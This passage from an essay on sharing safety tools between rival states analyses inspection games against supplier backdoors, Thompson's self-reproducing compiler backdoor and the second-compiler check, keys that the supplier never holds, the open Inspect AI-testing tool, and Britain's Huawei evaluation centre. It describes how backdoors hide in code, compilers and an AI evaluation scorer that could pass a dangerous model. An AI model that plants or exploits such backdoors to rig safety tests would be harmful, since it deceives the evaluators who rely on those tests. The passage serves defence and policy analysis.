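Suppose an inspection costs $100 million, an undetected backdoor would cost the recipient $5 billion, and B and C are both $10 billion. The supplier rigs 2% of its tools and the recipient inspects half of them. If C, the exposure cost, doubles to $20 billion, the supplier still rigs 2% but the recipient inspects only a third, so the share of tools in use that contain an undetected backdoor rises from 1% to 1.3%.

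Tsebelis's general result is that a heavier penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law, not how often people break it. This is a problem for the deterrence argument, because its public defenders talk mostly about how much exposure would hurt the supplier, while in the game the rate of tampering depends on the recipient's costs. If better software halves the price of an inspection to $50 million, the supplier rigs only 1% of its tools.

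In an exchange in the same journal, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated whether such a simple game is enough to support this result. Bianco argued that the players should meet repeatedly and Ordeshook that two players are too few, while Tsebelis defended the original analysis. Both objections matter for safety tools. A supplier that expects to offer more tools later has more to lose from being caught now, although that can only reduce tampering if recipients keep checking. Outside researchers and third states may also examine a tool for their own reasons, and they won't stop just because the recipient feels safe.

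The game also fits some tools better than others. A defence ministry might well install a rival's tenth routine update to a program that tests AI models without examining it, but no ministry would install a rival's missile lock unexamined just because fear of a scandal should deter the rival from backdooring it.

### Promising to inspect

A recipient can avoid this result by committing in advance to an inspection rate. In the example, if it announces that it will inspect 55% of tools and the supplier believes this, the supplier expects to lose by rigging any of them. The recipient then spends an average of $55 million per tool, compared with an expected cost of $100 million without the commitment, whether it inspects or not. With the commitment, a larger exposure cost (C) also helps the recipient. If C is $20 billion, it needs to inspect only slightly more than a third of tools.

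Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, reached a similar conclusion about treaties. An inspector that announces its strategy and credibly commits to it can deter violations with certainty, and both sides generally do better than when they choose at the same time. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, a survey of the field, call this kind of commitment "leadership". It works only if an inspection is likely enough to detect a violation. In the game above, d must exceed B/(B + C), which is 50% when B and C are equal. Below that, the supplier gains by tampering even if the recipient inspects every tool.

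Regular updates give the recipient a harder problem, because it may lack the resources to examine them all. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of chances to cheat. Suppose four updates are coming, the recipient can examine one thoroughly, and being caught would hurt the supplier as much as an undetected backdoor would benefit it. The recipient should examine the first update with probability 1/5. As long as it still has its inspection, it should examine the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/3, and the last for certain.

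The recipient can use these probabilities without knowing whether the supplier has already put a backdoor in an earlier update, because they are the same either way. If the recipient commits to the schedule, the supplier behaves honestly as long as an inspection remains. In von Stengel's model, however, the supplier can count the inspections and cheat after the last one. A state that examines software in its own laboratory should therefore keep secret which versions it has checked.

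A recipient's promise to inspect is hard to keep because inspections can look like a waste of money even when the policy is working. If the supplier is honest, inspectors will find no backdoor year after year, and a finance ministry will ask why it is paying for inspections. The recipient can make its promise more believable by writing the inspections into the agreement or by funding a permanent laboratory.

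### Sharing the idea and letting the recipient build the tool

The recipient can also avoid most of the problem by taking only a description of the tool, as the Soviet Union did with PALs, and building its own. The supplier then has no hardware or software in which to hide a backdoor.

A recipient may do better to build its own lock, even one that works less well than a foreign lock. Suppose a clean foreign lock is worth 1 to the recipient, a backdoored one is worth −50, and the recipient puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%. The foreign lock then has an expected value of 0.49. If the recipient's own engineers can build a lock with 60% of the benefit and a 0.1% chance of an equally harmful hidden weakness, its expected value is about 0.55.

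Describing a simple device reveals few of the supplier's secrets, but a full account of a modern lock might show the recipient how to get around the supplier's own locks. In the 1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories managed this risk in exchanges with their Russian and Chinese counterparts by agreeing on limits beforehand and focusing on protocols and general techniques rather than specific designs.

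A supplier can still hide a weakness in an idea it shares. The method may depend on numbers the supplier chose, as Dual_EC did, or leave out a danger the supplier wants the recipient to overlook. The recipient's engineers can replace unexplained numbers with their own, but they may not notice that a danger has been left out. They will also build the tool with other people's software and chips, which could contain backdoors too.

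### Keys the maker never had

On the hotline between Washington and Moscow, two rivals could use the same equipment without having to trust anything secret in it. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link for typed messages. They encrypted the messages with commercially available Norwegian machines. Each government made the key tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital.

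A key tape held a long series of random bits, and the machine only had to add them to the message. If the message is 1011 and the tape has 0110, adding each pair without carrying gives 1101. The receiver adds the same tape bits again and gets back 1011. If the tape is truly random and nobody reuses it, an eavesdropper without a copy learns only the length of the message from the transmitted bits. Hotline users supplied the random bits themselves, whereas the machines that Crypto AG sold generated their own, which gave the NSA something to weaken.

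The arrangement did not require either government to reveal any secrets, including its best methods, because the principle of the cipher was old and public. For a modern safety tool, the equivalent is a lock whose codes the recipient generates, or a program whose secret constants the recipient replaces before use. Either would defeat a backdoor that, like the one suspected in Dual_EC, depends on the supplier knowing a number.

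Fresh keys don't protect against a device that leaks its messages before encrypting them, as it might through faint radio signals, or against a kill switch that doesn't depend on the encryption. The hotline was also an easy case because both governments were meant to read every message, so they only needed to keep the contents from outsiders. But a state that installs a rival's monitor in its drones has a great deal to hide from the supplier.

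### Readable code and the compiler that lied about it

Publishing the source code lets the recipient, and anyone else, read how a program works. But a program called a compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that computers run, so the recipient also needs to know that the instructions on its computers came from the code it read.

The supplier can make the build reproducible, so that compiling the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. The recipient can then compile the published source and compare the result with the file the supplier delivered. If the two files match, the supplier hasn't added anything after publishing the source.

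In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why even this may not be enough. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code:

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a hidden password while translating it. The login program's source code remained clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the trick.
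2. The compiler was itself a program that an earlier copy of the compiler had translated. Thompson therefore added a second trick, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both tricks into the new copy.
3. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both tricks from the source. The compiler would go on adding them every time somebody used it to translate the clean source.

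The recipient of such a system could read every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. It could also rebuild both and get a perfect match, because the system's compiler would insert the backdoor again. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick could be hidden at a lower level, such as in a chip's built-in instructions, where it would be even harder to detect.

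Thompson apparently carried out his compiler attack inside his own organisation. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi that draws on forum posts, reports that a colleague in another department noticed the compiler file growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. A small bug in the backdoor caused the growth. If the story is right, someone found the backdoor only because of a bug that a careful agency would have tested for. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, treats the attack as an early example of a problem that now worries the whole software industry.

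A recipient has a good defence if it can get a second compiler from an unrelated source. It uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file will match the one it produces when it compiles its own source. If the files differ, something is wrong with one of the compilers or with the build. The test misses a backdoor only if both compilers contain the same one, and the recipient could make that very unlikely by writing a simple second compiler itself.

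Thompson was right that reading the source code is not enough. The recipient also needs at least one tool that the supplier could not have tampered with, but it doesn't have to write everything itself. Hardware is harder to check, because few states can make their own advanced chips.

Sharing open code reveals more of the supplier's secrets than sharing a written method does. If the supplier runs the same program on its own weapons, the recipient can study the code for weaknesses. Even building the program honestly from readable code would not expose a backdoor that looks like an ordinary mistake. This approach also helps little with the unreadable weights of a trained AI model. To reproduce them, the recipient would need the training data, an enormous amount of computing power and control over the random numbers used in training.

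### Inspect, an open tool for testing AI models

Britain's AI Security Institute has published the source code of Inspect, its software for testing AI models. A test in Inspect combines a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model, and a scorer that grades the answers. Any government can download the code, read it and run it on its own computers.

If the scorer contained a backdoor, it might pass a dangerous model. The recipient could check whether it fails models that the recipient has deliberately made unsafe. The recipient should also run the program on an isolated network, and take the public version rather than a special copy. A backdoor in the public version would endanger Britain and its allies as well, and researchers in many countries would have a chance to find it. Dual_EC shows that neither the shared danger nor the outside scrutiny guarantees that a public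 version is safe.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that general software for safety research could help a rival build more capable models, though they think the extra help may be small because so much similar software already exists.

Britain gives away few secrets by publishing the program, but the test questions are more sensitive. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain information that no government wants to spread, and a test of targeting models might reveal which failures the supplier has seen in its own models. A supplier is therefore likely to share the software and hold back the most valuable questions. An inspector can't learn what those questions cover by reading the code, so the recipient has to write its own questions.

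### Britain's centre for examining Huawei equipment

The longest public trial of inspection between wary partners took place in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and concerned equipment made by Huawei. In 2003 the telephone company BT told British officials that Huawei wanted to supply equipment for its new network. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), officials did not tell ministers until 2006, a year after BT signed the contract. They knew the government could block the deal but thought this would do too much damage to trade and diplomacy. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had warned that an attack through Huawei's equipment "would be very difficult to detect or prevent".

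Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. The company owned the centre and, as Channel 4's *Chinese hardware and the UK’s cybersecurity* noted, paid for it. Members of Parliament doubted that such a centre could be independent. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) records their recommendation that its staff work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, or at least that the government oversee the centre more closely.

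In 2014 the government set up a board to oversee the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, came to chair it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The centre's staff, 39 people at the end of 2019, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. The NCSC decided which products the centre examined and set a goal of examining every relevant product at least once every two years. That goal is close to the kind of advance commitment that deters in the inspection game.

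Closer study made the HCSEC Oversight Board less confident. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) found that the arrangements had sufficiently reduced any risks to national security, but its *2018 Annual Report* (2018) offered "only limited assurance" about the long term. Its *Annual Report 2020* (2020), which covers 2019, describes basic faults such as default passwords and badly written code that outsiders could reach. In one case, British phone companies had to take what the board called extraordinary action to protect their networks. Huawei then fixed those flaws but introduced another major one in the process.

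The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not the Chinese state, had caused the defects. That is some reassurance about intent, but a deliberate flaw is easy to hide in a product with hundreds of accidental ones. To apply Bayes' rule, a recipient also needs to know how likely the centre is to catch a backdoor, and can't work that out from a count of flaws.

The centre also struggled to show that it was examining the same software that British networks ran. The NCSC wanted to match every program in those networks with source code that the centre held, according to ITPro's *UK gov*. By the end of 2019 the centre had confirmed a match for eight product builds, and Huawei still had to arrange each one as a special project. Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, so the inspectors had to repeat much of their work. They couldn't benefit from inspections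 in other countries because they had no evidence that foreign customers used the same versions. The inspectors could have missed a backdoor in an unmatched program, a large patch or a chip.

In return for this access, Huawei paid money and gave its source code to a team that reported to GCHQ, a British intelligence agency that also breaks into foreign networks. The centre normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. But the board's report says the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details if the flaw was important enough to national security, as happened in 2019. A government might accept such terms for commercial telephone equipment, but it would be far more reluctant to let a rival's intelligence agency study a lock that it also used on its own missiles. The arrangement was also risky for Britain, because each report to Huawei would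 have shown a dishonest supplier where the inspectors were looking.

### Why Britain excluded Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government decided to limit but not end Huawei's role in its networks, and the centre's work was one of the conditions. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, cutting Huawei off from chips it had designed itself if they were made using American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to either rebuild its products around unfamiliar chips or create new design tools and factories under extreme time pressure. It thought gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

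The sanctions also threatened the centre directly. It was on the American trade blacklist because it was part of Huawei's British company, so the new rule could stop Huawei from sending it products and designs to examine.

In July the government banned phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment from 2021 and ordered them to remove what they had by 2027 (House of Commons Defence Committee, *The Security of 5G*, 2020). RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* stresses that the technical advice behind the decision did not rest on a new view of China's intentions, but acknowledges that the decision also suited a changed political climate. The technical reasons may therefore not have been the only ones.

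The arithmetic of inspection supports the official reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Britain put the chance of a backdoor at 20% and that the centre would have caught 92% of backdoors. A clean result would have lowered the chance to 2%. If unfamiliar chips cut the catch rate to 50%, a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor only to 11%, even though nobody has learned anything new about Huawei or China.

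The outcome therefore resulted from a third country's actions, not from any discovery in Banbury. Two states that rely on inspecting a shared safety tool face the same danger if it contains parts from elsewhere. A change of chip supplier may force the inspectors to start again, even if both governments still want the arrangement to work.

Huawei and the NCSC solved the legal problem in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company that was not on the American list. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei had by then fixed every vulnerability the centre reported during 2020, although its engineering had not improved overall. The centre still had years of older equipment to monitor, but the board expected the phone companies to send it far fewer new products.
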